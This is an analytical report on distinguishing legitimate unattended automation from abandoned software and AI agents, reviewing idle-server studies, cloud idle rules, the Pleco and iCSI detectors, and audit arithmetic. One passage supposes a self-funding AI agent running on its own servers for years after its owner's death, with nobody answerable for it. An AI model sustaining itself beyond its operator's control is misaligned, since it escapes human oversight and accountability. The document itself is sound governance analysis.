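# Telling unattended automation from abandoned software and AI agents

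## Why long silence does not show that software is abandoned

Most organisations run software that nobody watches. A program may copy files or send out a report at a set hour every day for years after anyone last looked at its code. Usually its owner intended this, but sometimes the owner has gone and nobody has switched the program off. The difference matters to administrators who want to clear out dead programs and to security teams who worry about forgotten ones that still hold passwords. A long time without human attention is a poor clue, because programs that are still wanted can also go untouched for years.

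Two companies might each run a job that compiles a sales report at two o'clock every night and that nobody has edited for four years. At the first company, the finance team opens the report each morning, and an engineer would fix the job if it broke, but it never has. At the second, the only engineer who understood the job left three years ago, and the managers who used to read the report have moved to a different tool. Someone who inspected the two servers would find the same code, the same last-edited date and the same few minutes of work each night.

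The usual tool for starting such jobs is cron. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, an account of how Google runs scheduled work, describes it as a Unix utility that launches arbitrary jobs at times a user chooses. The user writes a command and its schedule on a line in a configuration file. A background process reads the file and launches each command at its scheduled time, without tracking what happens to it afterwards. Only the configuration file has to survive a reboot, so a line written in 2021 will keep launching its command across restarts until somebody deletes the line or the machine fails. Cron is designed to do this without a person. O'Reilly's *Essential Administrative Techniques*, a textbook for system administrators, says the work happens "without any explicit action by the system administrator".

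Other kinds of software are just as quiet. A scraper visits web pages on a schedule and copies data such as prices. In a data pipeline, one program extracts records, the next cleans them and another loads them into a database. The programs often pass work along through a queue, which holds tasks until they can be processed. Many of these programs run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. A cloud customer can create one in minutes and then forget it. The programs usually sign in to other systems through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so a recent login doesn't show that anyone is around. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agents companies now deploy can read and write data,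 call tools and start workflows. Many of them also run on schedules.

### Two questions inside one word

Calling a program abandoned implies that nobody still wants what it does and that nobody is still responsible for it, but one of these can be true without the other.

The operator of a program is the person or organisation that runs it, can change or stop it, and answers for it. A company is legally answerable for every program on its servers, including the ones no employee knows about, so a workable test is whether some person or team inside the company has charge of the program. If nobody does, the program is ownerless, however useful it may be. A program is abandoned only if it is ownerless and nobody wants it any more, and an abandoned program may still be running. Unattended automation, by contrast, is a program meant to run without routine human involvement, whose operator still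 exists and still wants it.

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from a very large number of software packages, does better than most companies at separating whether software has a maintainer from whether anyone still needs it. When the volunteer who maintains a package gives it up, Debian lists the package as orphaned. Debian's *Work-needing packages report for Jan 16, 2026* (2026) counted 1,138 orphaned packages. Debian's *Work-Needing and Prospective Packages* instructs volunteers to find a new maintainer for an orphaned package as soon as possible. Only if a package stays orphaned for a very long time do volunteers ask whether anyone still needs it, and they request its removal if no one does. Debian's running list, *Orphaned packages*, showed that a tool named apt-move had been orphaned for 6,284 days, a little over seventeen years.

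Many orphaned packages, which have lost their maintainers, still have users. Debian's *Work-needing packages report for Sep 19, 2025* (2025) lists ddd, a graphical front end for debugging programs, as newly orphaned, with 1,744 reported installations.

Debian's *Package removal efforts* gives a rule of thumb for deleting packages. A package normally qualifies if it has very few users, has either release-critical bugs or available alternatives, and shows at least one sign of neglect: no upload by the maintainer in years, a dead original project, or a missing maintainer. Under this rule, years without an upload are not enough reason to delete a package that people use. Debian has an easier problem than a company with a mysterious nightly cron job, because Debian can look up roughly how many people have installed a package and the company has no such count for the job.

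*Adoption request for ftools*, a post on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the movement behind Wikipedia, concerns a maintainer who had retired from the site and whose tools were offline. The automated tasks had been switched off and the code archived, so the shutdown looked deliberate. It still caused trouble for people who relied on the tools, and one of them asked to take the tools over and asked that nobody delete them in the meantime. Elsewhere on Phabricator, an administrator describes tools that had filled large amounts of disk space for years while their maintainers did not respond. The administrator thinks a number of them were probably abandoned, but the proposal is still to try the maintainers once more before cleaning up.

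Buffer's *What We Learned After Finding 7 Forgotten Jobs Running for 5 Years* (2026) describes a clear case of the unwanted kind. Buffer, which makes software for managing social media accounts, used to send its customers birthday emails. A scheduled task searched the whole customer database for birthdays matching the day's date. In 2020 the engineers moved to a different email tool and forgot to remove the task, which ran for five more years. It was one of seven such leftovers, and the company says knowledge of them faded as the people who had created them left.

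That leaves programs that have an operator but no use. In *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection*, Shen, Young and colleagues asked eight owners at IBM's research division which of their 51 virtual machines were doing productive work. After several rounds of checking, 18 of the machines turned out to be unproductive. The owners were reachable, but they had at first said that 8 of those 18 were productive.

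| Case | Still wanted? | Operator present? | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended automation | Yes | Yes | A monthly payroll job, as in Davidovič | To be left alone |
| Useful but ownerless | Yes | No | The ddd debugger front end, from Debian | A new owner |
| Unwanted but owned | No | Yes | Machines whose owners wrongly thought them productive, from Shen and colleagues | The owner's decision to shut it down |
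| Abandoned | No | No | The birthday-email task, from Buffer | Shutting down, after a check |

A detector that labels everything outside the top row "abandoned" will recommend the wrong remedy for much of what it finds. Deleting a useful but ownerless program hurts the people who depend on it. Finding a new owner for the birthday task would have kept a pointless program running and given an engineer responsibility for its security updates. Some commercial tools distinguish these cases. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender*, for example, suggests deleting little-used projects and finding new owners for busy ones whose owners are inactive.

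A program is idle when it has little or no computing activity, but idleness alone does not show whether the program is abandoned. Shen and colleagues point out that a standby machine for disaster recovery may do almost nothing and still be important to the business, while a useless machine can look busy because backup software and virus scanners keep running on it.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive occurs when a detector classifies legitimate unattended automation as abandoned. A missed case occurs when it classifies an abandoned program as legitimate. Acting on a false positive may stop an essential process such as payroll, which is worse than the effects of a missed case, which wastes some money and leaves a security hole open for longer.

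In the IBM experiment, Shen and colleagues built a tool called Pleco, which traces whether any user or other productive machine depends on a given machine, and compared its results with the owners' corrected labels. The counts from that comparison show how the measures are related, treating "unproductive" as equivalent to "abandoned".

| | Pleco flagged it | Pleco left it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
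| Really unproductive | 18 | 0 (missed cases) | 18 |
| Really productive | 7 (false positives) | 26 | 33 |
| Total | 25 | 26 | 51 |

The base rate is the share of all examined programs that are abandoned, here 18 of 51, or 35%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are abandoned, here 18 of 25, or 72%. Pleco also assigned each flag a confidence level. An administrator who acted only on the seven high-confidence flags would have been right about six, a precision of 86%, but would have left the other twelve abandoned programs running.

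We can also use the base rate to estimate how little silence proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of nightly report jobs are abandoned, and that 90% of the healthy ones go four years without an edit because they never break. Abandoned jobs all go without edits. Out of 1,000 jobs, 100 abandoned ones and 810 healthy ones would be silent, so a silent job would have a 100 in 910 chance of being abandoned. Four years of silence would therefore raise the probability of abandonment from 10% to about 11%.

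If *b* is the base rate of abandonment and *s* is the share of healthy programs that would stay silent for that long, the chance that a silent program is abandoned is *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*). For a program whose team normally changes it every month, perhaps one healthy example in a hundred would go four years without an edit. With a base rate of 10%, the formula then gives 92%. The same length of silence is stronger evidence of abandonment when fewer healthy programs of that kind would stay silent that long.

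A detector that looks at a program's own activity can also mistake a working program for an abandoned one if its observation window, the period it examines before deciding, is too short. In *Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*, Yang, Arora and colleagues sorted thousands of virtual machines by their use of processor, memory, network and disk, and classed a machine as non-productive if it had stayed in the inactive state for the last seven days. A machine that only runs a monthly payroll could meet that description in most weeks of the year.

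### Reading the published figures

Studies in this field differ in which class they call positive, so anyone comparing them has to check. For Shen and colleagues the positive class is "unproductive", so a useful machine that Pleco classifies as unproductive is a false positive. *iCSI* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) describes a later system for the same purpose, also tested at IBM and developed with two of Pleco's creators, but its positive class is "active". A machine that iCSI classifies as inactive while somebody is using it is therefore a false negative. Kim, Zeng and colleagues report 47 of these among 750 machines, all of which are false positives under the definitions given above. They treat them as the most serious kind of error, because a user whose machine is suspended or deleted can lose data and settings.

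The two papers use opposite labels, so their recall figures measure different things. In Shen and colleagues' paper, recall is the share of useless machines that the tool caught. The recall of 0.90 that Kim and colleagues report is the share of machines in use that iCSI correctly identified as in use. Both figures are useful, but they should not be compared directly.

A deeper limitation is that these studies measure whether a machine is useful, not whether anyone still operates it. Kim and colleagues got their ground-truth labels by asking the users of all 750 machines, and Shen and colleagues got theirs from the eight owners in their study. This method needs someone to answer, so the accuracy figures cannot show how well either system would recognise a program whose operator had vanished. Yang and colleagues had no ground-truth labels. All three schemes would classify a machine as productive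 if it still did valuable work three years after its last administrator left, which would be correct but would not reveal that the operator was missing.

The gap between the two questions may matter more for AI agents. Pogorelec reports an analysis by Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. But some agents run only monthly or quarterly. One on a quarterly schedule goes about 90 days between runs, so it would enter and leave the 60-day figure four times a year while working normally. The 180-day figure is harder to explain that way. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes an unused agent "because in most companies nobody owns it". That is plausible, but time since the last run measures idleness, and an agent without an owner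 may still be running.

Software without an owner could even support itself. A forgotten virtual machine in a commercial cloud usually stops at some point because nobody pays the bill, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask what happens when an agent can earn enough to pay for its own servers. Such an agent might run for years after its owner's death, a prospect that Hu and Fangting (2026) explore through speculative fiction in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. If it then caused harm, a search for the person responsible would find nobody. If it earned its money from willing customers, it would also be wanted, so it would belong in the second row of the table of cases, useful but ownerless. A detector that looked only for inactivity would classify it as healthy.

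## How much automation runs untouched, and how much of it is abandoned

The nightly-report example assumed that 10% of such jobs are abandoned, but no measured figure seems to exist. Researchers have counted servers that do nothing and jobs that start on a timer, and both groups are large. These counts give some idea of what a detector will encounter, which matters because it will be right more often in a fleet full of unused servers than in one that somebody cleaned up last year.

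### Servers that do nothing

The best-known count comes from company data centres. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, found that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers had done no useful work for at least six months. Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, repeated the count with twelve facilities instead of five. The larger sample had more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines (Koomey, *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*). All the data came from customers of TSO Logic, which sells software for measuring how companies use their servers, and those customers may differ from other companies.

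Every five minutes, the software checked for five kinds of activity: network traffic, users, processor use, memory use and open connections to other machines. The study merged these readings into 15-minute intervals and marked each interval active or inactive. A server counted as active if it showed activity in at least 288 of 5,760 intervals, or 5%. It counted as idle, in a narrower sense than the one used above, if it showed some activity but fell below that threshold. It counted as comatose only if it showed none of the five kinds of activity for six months or more.

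By these definitions, about 25% of the physical servers and about 30% of the virtual machines were comatose. The 25% combines 2014 data from the original five facilities with 2015 data from the seven new ones, where the share was 23%. Koomey and Taylor wanted an estimate for companies that had not yet tried to remove comatose servers, so they used the 2014 data for the original facilities, some of which had since removed theirs.

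Requiring no activity on all five measures is a sensible precaution, because Koomey and Taylor had warned in 2015 that processor and memory readings alone cannot establish that a server is comatose. But a server that is switched on always uses a little processor time and memory to run its operating system, so "no activity" must mean activity below some threshold, which the 2017 study doesn't give.

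The 5,760 quarter-hours also fall short of six months. At 96 a day, they cover 60 days, whereas six months would need about 17,500. The number would fit 180 days of monitoring for eight hours a day, though Koomey and Taylor mention no such restriction. If the software monitored servers only during office hours, a server that worked only at night would have looked comatose.

Suppose servers are monitored around the clock, and one of them only runs a ten-minute job at two o'clock every night and is otherwise quiet enough to count as inactive. That server is active in one quarter-hour a day, about 1% of the intervals, so it counts as idle. It would need to be active in five quarter-hours a day to count as active overall. A server that runs one ten-minute job a year counts as comatose unless the run falls within the monitoring period, in which case it counts as idle.

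| Job, alone on its server | Active intervals in 60 days | Label after 60 days | Label after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes every night | 60 of 5,760 | Idle | Idle |
| 75 minutes every night | 300 of 5,760 | Active | Active |
| Ten minutes every quarter | 0 or 1 | Comatose about one time in three, otherwise idle | Idle |
| Ten minutes every year | 0 or 1 | Comatose about five times in six, otherwise idle | Comatose about half the time, otherwise idle |

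So the confusion over dates makes no difference to the nightly job but matters a good deal for the quarterly one. Either way, the comatose label puts little of a company's ordinary scheduled work at risk, because most of it runs more than once a quarter. The label's weakness is that it misses abandoned programs that are still working. For example, a server devoted to Buffer's daily birthday task would have been classed as idle or active, never comatose.

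### What happened when managers saw the list

A count of inactive servers doesn't show how many are still needed. The closest thing to a test is what the five original facilities did with their results. One did not allow the release of its 2015 data. In the other four, the comatose share fell from 34% to 8% in a year. Koomey and Taylor attribute the drop to managers learning how much money they were wasting and getting rid of the machines.

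The cohort had changed in the meantime, but that doesn't seem to explain the fall from 34% to 8%. The missing facility can't explain it, because the 34% already excludes that facility. Some of the remaining four added servers, which would lower the comatose share even if nobody removed any, but the fleet would have had to more than quadruple for growth alone to produce the fall. The published percentages suggest that it hardly grew. In 2015, about 20% of all servers were comatose, with 8% in the old facilities and 23% in the new ones. The old facilities must therefore have held about a fifth of the 16,000 servers, or roughly 3,200, compared with about 3,000 the year before.

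Most of the fall therefore looks real. About three quarters of the comatose servers left the count within a year, which is decent evidence that many of them were unneeded. The evidence would be stronger if the study recorded how many servers the managers examined and kept, or how many they had to switch back on. Some may have left the count because somebody gave them new work. The remaining 8% could include standby machines that managers kept on purpose, as well as unneeded ones that nobody had removed yet. The facility that withheld its data may also have done less to remove unneeded servers.

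Like the IBM studies, this one measured usefulness, so the fall doesn't show how many operators had gone missing. The 2015 study also counted servers that companies had bought but would never use because they had so much spare capacity, and the owners of those servers may be attentive.

### Work that starts on a timer

Cloud providers have published good data on the other end of the mix, healthy programs that run without anyone asking them to. In function-as-a-service, a customer uploads a small piece of code called a function, and the provider runs it whenever a trigger fires. The trigger may be a web request, a message in a queue or a timer, which does the same job as cron.

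Shahrad, Fonseca and colleagues (*Serverless in the Wild*, 2020) recorded every run on Microsoft's Azure Functions for two weeks in July 2019. Timers triggered 15.6% of the functions but only 2.0% of the runs, because most timers fire infrequently. An administrator who looked only at traffic would barely notice the scheduled work. The 15.6% is the more relevant figure for a detector, which classifies programs rather than runs.

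Customers group their functions into applications, and 29% of these applications had at least one timer. About 13% had only timers, so no outside request ever started them. Counting timers probably misses some automatic work, because about a tenth of the applications without a timer still ran at almost perfectly even intervals. Shahrad and colleagues think outside devices such as sensors could be triggering these runs on a schedule.

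Long gaps between runs were normal, with about 45% of applications running once an hour or less on average. The two-week trace is also too short to capture the slowest jobs reliably. A monthly job has only about an even chance of running in that time, and a yearly one will almost certainly not appear.

Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Serverless Workloads*, compared eight such traces from five platforms. The most recent trace to record triggers dates from 2025 and covers 31 days on Huawei's cloud. In it, timers triggered 42.2% of functions and web requests triggered 36.9%. In the public version of the 2019 Azure data, timers triggered 27.6% of functions. Akbari and colleagues interpret the difference as a shift over time from work people request to work machines schedule.

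That may be happening, but these figures don't establish it, because they come from two companies with different customers. The public Azure data is also only a subset of what Shahrad and colleagues analysed, and their figure for the whole platform in the same fortnight was 15.6%. The two Azure figures therefore differ by 12 percentage points, almost as much as the 15 points between the Azure subset and Huawei. It is safer to say that timers start somewhere between a sixth and two fifths of functions, depending on the platform.

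In the Huawei trace, the median user's functions received four requests a day, while the busiest 1% of functions handled over 99% of the traffic. A rule that treated low traffic as a sign of abandonment would flag a large share of Huawei's paying customers. Uptime is also a poor sign of use. Akbari and colleagues examined a 66-day trace of IBM's service, published in 2026, in which at least half of the workloads were set to keep one copy running even when no requests arrived. Some copies ran for the whole 66 days.

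### Jobs that repeat, and how often people change them

Large companies also run clusters, groups of machines that share the work of analysing data. *Runtime Variation in Big Data Analytics* (2023) reports that Cosmos, Microsoft's internal system, has more than 300,000 machines and processes over 600,000 jobs a day. It cites earlier findings that 40–60% of these jobs recur. *Cost Models for Big Data Query Processing* (2020) gives a much higher share for jobs written in SCOPE, the query language that Cosmos uses. In four production clusters, only 7–20% of the jobs on a given day were one-off requests, and the rest were mostly hourly or daily jobs, such as those that feed regular reports. The two papers' figures could differ because they cover different clusters or use different rules for deciding when two jobs are the same.

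These percentages are shares of runs, and converting them into shares of programs requires knowing how often each program runs. If 40% of 600,000 jobs run each day are recurring, those 240,000 runs could come from 240,000 daily programs or 10,000 hourly ones.

*Learned Query Superoptimization* (2023) counts something closer to programs, using a year of logs from a large corporation's data warehouse. It counts query templates, which are database queries that software runs repeatedly with different values filled in. Of 12,848 templates, 10,983 appeared in the logs over a span of six months to a year, and those took up 31% of the cluster's computing time. Once a company sets up a recurring query, it seems to usually stay in place. Some of these templates serve dashboards that people open every morning, but others may fill reports that nobody reads, and the logs look the same in both cases.

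People can also still be changing automation that has run for a long time. *The Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (2021) cites a study of a large Microsoft cluster in which people updated the applications behind more than half of the recurring jobs within one month. For 15–20% of the jobs, at least a tenth of the source code changed. So people maintain a good deal of scheduled work, even though nobody starts it by hand.

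This gives a rough value for *s*, the share of healthy programs that stay silent, in the formula from the previous section. If just under half of healthy recurring jobs go a month without an update, and abandoned ones never get any, a month of silence raises a 10% chance of abandonment to about 18%. A single month of data doesn't show whether the same jobs get updated every month. If they do, the other half could work well for years without an update, and longer silence would add almost no evidence of abandonment.

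### AI agents that have not run

The available count for AI agents is cruder. Pogorelec reports Arrakis's figures that 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. They come from the company's *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*, which covers a 12-week period. Arrakis's press release, which Hackread published as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), calls these agents dormant.

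Arrakis, a security start-up with around 20 employees according to the news site CTech, benefits commercially when dormant agents sound alarming. Its customers were also already looking for agent security. These facts don't make the count wrong, but it would be unwise to apply the 76% figure to agents in general.

Slow schedules alone probably don't explain the 76%. A working weekly or monthly agent never goes 60 days without a run, and a quarterly one is past the 60-day mark for only about 31 of every 91 days. Even if every agent in the sample were quarterly, only about 34% would count as dormant on a given day, assuming their runs were spread evenly over the calendar. If they all ran on the first day of the quarter, a count in the last week would classify them all as dormant.

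A dormant agent that waits for requests may be silent only because nobody has needed it lately. About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the request. Other dormant agents may be experiments that an employee tried twice and left switched on. Those are unwanted, but the employee may well still work at the company.

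### Estimating how many operators are gone

None of these figures measures how often automation has lost its operator. The comatose share, the Arrakis figures and the three workload types into which Yang and colleagues divided IBM's virtual machines all measure inactivity. The timer and recurring-job figures describe how programs start and how often they repeat. Multiplying the figures together wouldn't give the rate of lost operators either, because nobody has measured how often inactivity and a missing operator occur together.

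An organisation can estimate its own base rate by drawing a few hundred programs at random from a complete list and investigating each one thoroughly, including busy ones that no detector would flag. The auditor has to find out whether a person or team accepts responsibility for each program and whether anyone still wants what it does. Recognising a program's name shouldn't count as accepting responsibility for it. The auditor should also check first answers about usefulness, because the owners in the IBM study had to correct many of theirs.

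If 40 programs in a sample of 400 are abandoned, the estimated base rate *p* is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* programs is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin would take four times as many programs. Checking 400 programs at an hour each would take one person ten weeks, so few organisations will want to check many more. When abandonment is rare, the uncertainty is larger relative to the rate. If only 4 of the 400 were abandoned, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%.

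Some investigations will end without an answer, and the auditor should keep those programs in the sample. Abandoned programs have no operator to reply, so dropping the unresolved ones would make the base rate look too low. If 20 further programs in the sample remained unresolved, the auditor should report that between 10% and 15% of the sample is abandoned, before allowing for sampling error.

The inventory may also be incomplete, which is a worse problem. Koomey and Taylor observe that many companies don't know how many servers they have. Agents seem no easier to count. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations had AI agents they hadn't known about. A forgotten program is more likely than a busy one to be missing from an inventory, so a sample drawn from the inventory will tend to understate how much automation is abandoned.

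Comparing two lists from separate sources gives a rough estimate of how many programs are on neither. Suppose billing records show 600 programs and network traffic shows 800, with 480 on both lists. The network list then includes 80% of the billed programs. If it includes 80% of all programs, there are about 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 920, so about 80 are on neither. This calculation assumes that absence from one list is unrelated to absence from the other. But forgotten programs probably tend to be missing from both, so the real number is likely to be higher than 80.

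The sample also has to match the programs the detector will examine. If the detector examines only programs that have been silent for a year, the auditor should sample from those, since their base rate of abandonment will usually be higher than the whole fleet's. Different kinds of software may need separate samples. In a company with 9,000 cron jobs and 1,000 AI agents, a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 agents, too few to say much about them. Auditing 200 of each would be more informative. If 5% of the jobs and 30% of the agents were abandoned, the company-wide rate of 7.5% would be a poor estimate for either group.

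Even a careful estimate goes out of date. The share of comatose servers at the four facilities in the server study fell from 34% to 8% in a year, and a lost-operator rate could change as quickly after a clean-up or a round of redundancies. Repeating the audit would show how fast new cases appear. The base rate depends on that as much as on how long each case lasts. If 2% of a company's programs become abandoned each year and each then runs for five years, as Buffer's birthday task did, about 10% of its programs will be abandoned at any given time. If the company removed each one within six months, about 1% would be.

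## What activity, schedules and connections reveal about a running program

An audit that takes an hour per program is too slow for a whole fleet, so most organisations start with software that monitors each machine's activity. The simplest tools compare processor and network use with a fixed limit. More elaborate ones trace which machines depend on each other, or identify each machine's purpose. In the tests below, which mostly cover whole virtual machines, a false positive is a useful machine that a tool classified as useless.

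### Fixed limits on processor and network use

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a virtual machine as idle if its processor use peaks below 5% and its network traffic stays under 5 megabytes a day for 14 days. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, checks the last seven days by default and recommends shutting a machine down if outbound network use is below 2%, processor use is below 3% in at least 95% of the readings, and the highest average processor reading of the last three days is no more than 2%.

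The rule is looser than Microsoft's description of these as machines that customers didn't use at all in the past week. A job that runs for less than 8.4 hours a week, or 5% of the time, has no effect on the 95% test. If the job runs every night, the three-day test picks up the latest run and keeps the machine from meeting all three conditions. If it runs for an hour every Sunday, that test excludes the machine for only about three days. For the other four, the machine can meet all three conditions, as long as the job doesn't send much data.

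Microsoft lets customers extend the seven-day window to as many as 90 days, but this may not help with rare jobs. A job that runs for one hour a month accounts for an even smaller share of the readings than one that runs for an hour a week, and the published peak test still covers only three days. A longer window helps more under the AWS rule, where one burst of processor use keeps a machine off the list. AWS (2026) lets customers set the window for idle checks, and for choosing machine sizes it recommends 32 days for monthly patterns and 93 for seasonal or quarterly ones. Google Cloud also compares processor and network use with preset limits, but its window can't be longer than 14 days.

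The table shows what these rules would do to an otherwise quiet machine that runs a demanding one-hour job once a month and sends little data.

| Provider | Default window | Days in a 30-day month when the machine would look idle |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 14 days | About 16 |
| Microsoft | 7 days, with a three-day peak test | About 27 |
| Google Cloud | 14 days, which is also the longest | At least 16 |

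AWS uses a longer window for WorkSpaces, the desktops it rents out for individual employees. A WorkSpace counts as idle only after 63 days without a connection. AWS says this window, which is two monthly billing cycles plus a week, avoids flagging desktops that people use for payroll, monthly accounts or quarterly work. It is long enough for payroll and monthly accounts, but a desktop opened one day each quarter goes about 90 days between uses, so it would look idle for roughly the four weeks before each use.

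Besides the problem of short windows, background software can keep a useless machine off the list. Under the AWS rule, one virus scan that pushes the processor above 5% is enough to keep it off for two weeks.

Useful machines often show little activity. *Coach* (2025), a study of more than a million Azure virtual machines over two weeks in May 2024, describes low use as "ubiquitous in cloud platforms". Kim, Zeng and colleagues, in *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs*, measured 200 machines in a company data centre over five working days and found that 80% used less than a tenth of their processor capacity. Looking into individual cases, they found that some of these machines were in use, for example by somebody slowly editing code, which puts almost no load on a processor. Microsoft's exceptions to its rule include machines kept for disaster recovery or expected traffic,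 and it tells customers to dismiss the recommendation in those cases.

Changing the limit doesn't solve this, because a weekly virus scan and a weekly payroll run can produce the same readings. A higher limit flags more machines, both useless and useful, and a lower limit flags fewer of both.

AWS's newest rules avoid part of this problem by counting requests instead of measuring how much computing a program does. An endpoint in SageMaker, its machine-learning service, counts as idle if it receives no requests for 14 days. A virus scan doesn't send requests to the endpoint, so it can't make an idle endpoint look in use. But this test only works for programs that wait for requests, which excludes scheduled jobs because they start on their own.

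### Adding up weak clues

Another approach combines many signals in the hope that their errors cancel out. In *HERO vs. Zombie*, Elinav, Moshinky and colleagues describe HERO, which scores each machine on seven tests: processor use, memory use, network traffic, time since the last restart, frequency of restarts, software version, and whether the name contains a word such as "test" or "temp". HERO multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. An administrator then confirms which of the suspected machines are useless, and HERO adjusts the weights.

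In a laboratory test on 33 machines, one round of training raised the share of useless machines that HERO caught from 36% to 45% and lowered the share of working machines it wrongly flagged from 18% to 14%. The paper reports 8 useless machines and 25 working ones, but the percentages fit 11 and 22 better. If those counts are right, the trained version flagged five machines correctly and three wrongly.

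The working machines ran scripts that created random network traffic and used the processor for long periods, so the test provides little evidence about scheduled jobs. Some of HERO's checks would probably make such jobs look abandoned, because one would expect a program that has worked for years without anyone touching it to have an old software version and a long time since its last restart.

### Tracing dependencies back to people

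Pleco, the IBM tool from the first section, classifies virtual machines by who uses them. Shen and colleagues took the idea from garbage collection, which many programming languages use to free memory that a program can no longer reach through any chain of references. Pleco builds a graph in which an arrow runs from each user or machine to the machines it depends on. All human users and outside applications form a single starting point, the root. If no chain of arrows leads from the root to a machine, Pleco classifies the machine as unproductive.

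Pleco finds the arrows using knowledge modules, each written for a particular kind of application. A module may read network records, logs or configuration files. Configuration files help because they name the database an application relies on, even when no connection is open. Recent logins provide arrows from the root.

Pleco gives each arrow a confidence level from 0 (inactive) to 3 (almost certainly active). A remote login from yesterday gets a high level, and a connection that has sat idle for more than a week gets a lower one. Pleco then removes arrows in stages:

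1. It removes the arrows at level 0. Machines that the root can no longer reach are unproductive with high confidence.
2. It removes the arrows at level 1. Machines that drop out now are unproductive with medium confidence.
3. It removes the arrows at level 2. Machines that drop out now are unproductive with low confidence, and the rest are productive.

Pleco in effect scores each chain by its weakest link and each machine by its best chain. For example, a reporting server might query a database every hour, which is a level 3 link, while the only link between the server and employees is at level 1. The database's best chain then scores only 1, so Pleco flags both machines with medium confidence. More queries wouldn't raise the database's score, because the only machine sending them may itself be useless.

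The graph has gaps wherever an application has no knowledge module, and a missing arrow can make a useful machine look useless. Pleco therefore checks its flags with a decision tree, a classifier that sorts machines through a series of tests on their processor, network and disk use. Pleco raises a flag's confidence by one level if the tree gives the machine more than an 80% chance of being unproductive, and lowers it by one level if the tree gives more than an 80% chance of being active. Lowering a low-confidence flag clears the machine. The tree never flags a machine that the graph has cleared.

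In IBM's test, six of the seven high-confidence flags and 12 of the 18 medium-confidence ones were correct, but the samples are too small to show that the higher level is more reliable. The 95% confidence intervals for precision are 42% to nearly 100% for high-confidence flags and 41% to 87% for medium-confidence ones. The decision tree alone made few wrong flags but missed many useless machines, probably because background software made them look busy. The graph alone found every useless machine but made more wrong flags.

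The test may also have been easier than it would be at an ordinary company. Shen and colleagues note that IBM's research cloud had less background software than a production cloud and no disaster-recovery machines.

The direction of the arrows also causes a problem for unattended automation. Arrows lead to a web server because it receives requests, but the nightly sales report job in the first section fetches its own data and emails the result. Managers may read the report every morning without ever connecting to the machine that produced it. Unless a knowledge module records who receives the report, the job has no arrow from the root, and Pleco would treat it the same way as Buffer's birthday task.

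### When owners give the wrong answer

The owners in the Pleco study at first called eight useless machines productive and one productive machine useless. Pleco's display of what was running on each machine helped them correct all nine labels.

Going by the owners' first answers, 11 machines (22%) were useless, instead of 35%. Pleco's precision would have fallen further, from 72% to 40–44%, because only 10 or 11 of its 25 flags would have matched those answers. A study that accepts owners' first answers can therefore count many correct flags as false positives.

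The corrected labels are better, but they aren't independent of Pleco. Its evidence helped persuade the owners, and they had less reason to recheck a machine that both they and Pleco had classified as productive. Some useless machines may therefore have gone unnoticed, in which case Pleco missed more than the zero cases recorded. A fairer test would have someone investigate each machine without seeing Pleco's classification.

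Unsurprisingly, most of the errors were in favour of keeping machines. Kim and colleagues point out that the cost of a machine in a company's private cloud rarely reaches the employee who uses it. An owner loses almost nothing by keeping a useless machine but may lose work by giving up a useful one.

### Judging a machine by its purpose

Work on iCSI, the later IBM system, began with a search for measurements that correlate with usefulness. For 70 machines, Kim and colleagues calculated how strongly each of 27 measurements correlated with users' reports of whether the machines were active. None of the correlations reached 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

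The users explained that machines behave differently in use depending on their purpose. Data analysis machines use their processors heavily, while software development machines do little computing but have people logging in all day. Kim and colleagues found strong correlations once they sorted the machines by purpose. For analysis machines, the processor use of the users' own programs had a correlation of 0.95. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because dividing 70 machines among five purposes left small groups, but the researchers excluded these machines from the later test.

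Kim and colleagues built iCSI around this finding. It works in four steps:

1. It picks out the obvious cases. These are machines with no restart in six months, no login in three months, no significant program running and no connections to other machines. The rules catch only 5–7% of inactive machines.
2. It infers each remaining machine's purpose from the programs running on it. The system recognises 25 kinds of significant program and gives little or no weight to maintenance software such as virus scanners. A machine can have several purposes with different weights.
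3. It runs a separate classifier for each purpose. Each one outputs 1 for active or 0 for inactive, and iCSI takes the weighted average, Σ*wψ* / Σ*w*, where *w* is the weight of a purpose and *ψ* is the output for it. A machine that is 70% storage and 30% development, with outputs of 0 and 1, scores 0.3. Anything up to 0.5 counts as inactive.
4. It checks network connections. If an apparently inactive machine is connected to an active one, iCSI reclassifies it as active.

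The last step helps with clusters, where one machine hands out work to others that show few signs of use themselves.

The test on 750 machines ran for four weeks and involved about 200 owners. iCSI produced 47 false positives and would have produced 69 without the network check. On the same machines, Pleco produced 115 and Garbo produced 127. Garbo, a tool by Netanel Cohen and Anat Bremler-Barr for cleaning up AWS accounts, also follows a graph of dependencies, but it starts from a list of core resources that the customer supplies. Anything the customer leaves off the list is at risk unless something on the list depends on it.

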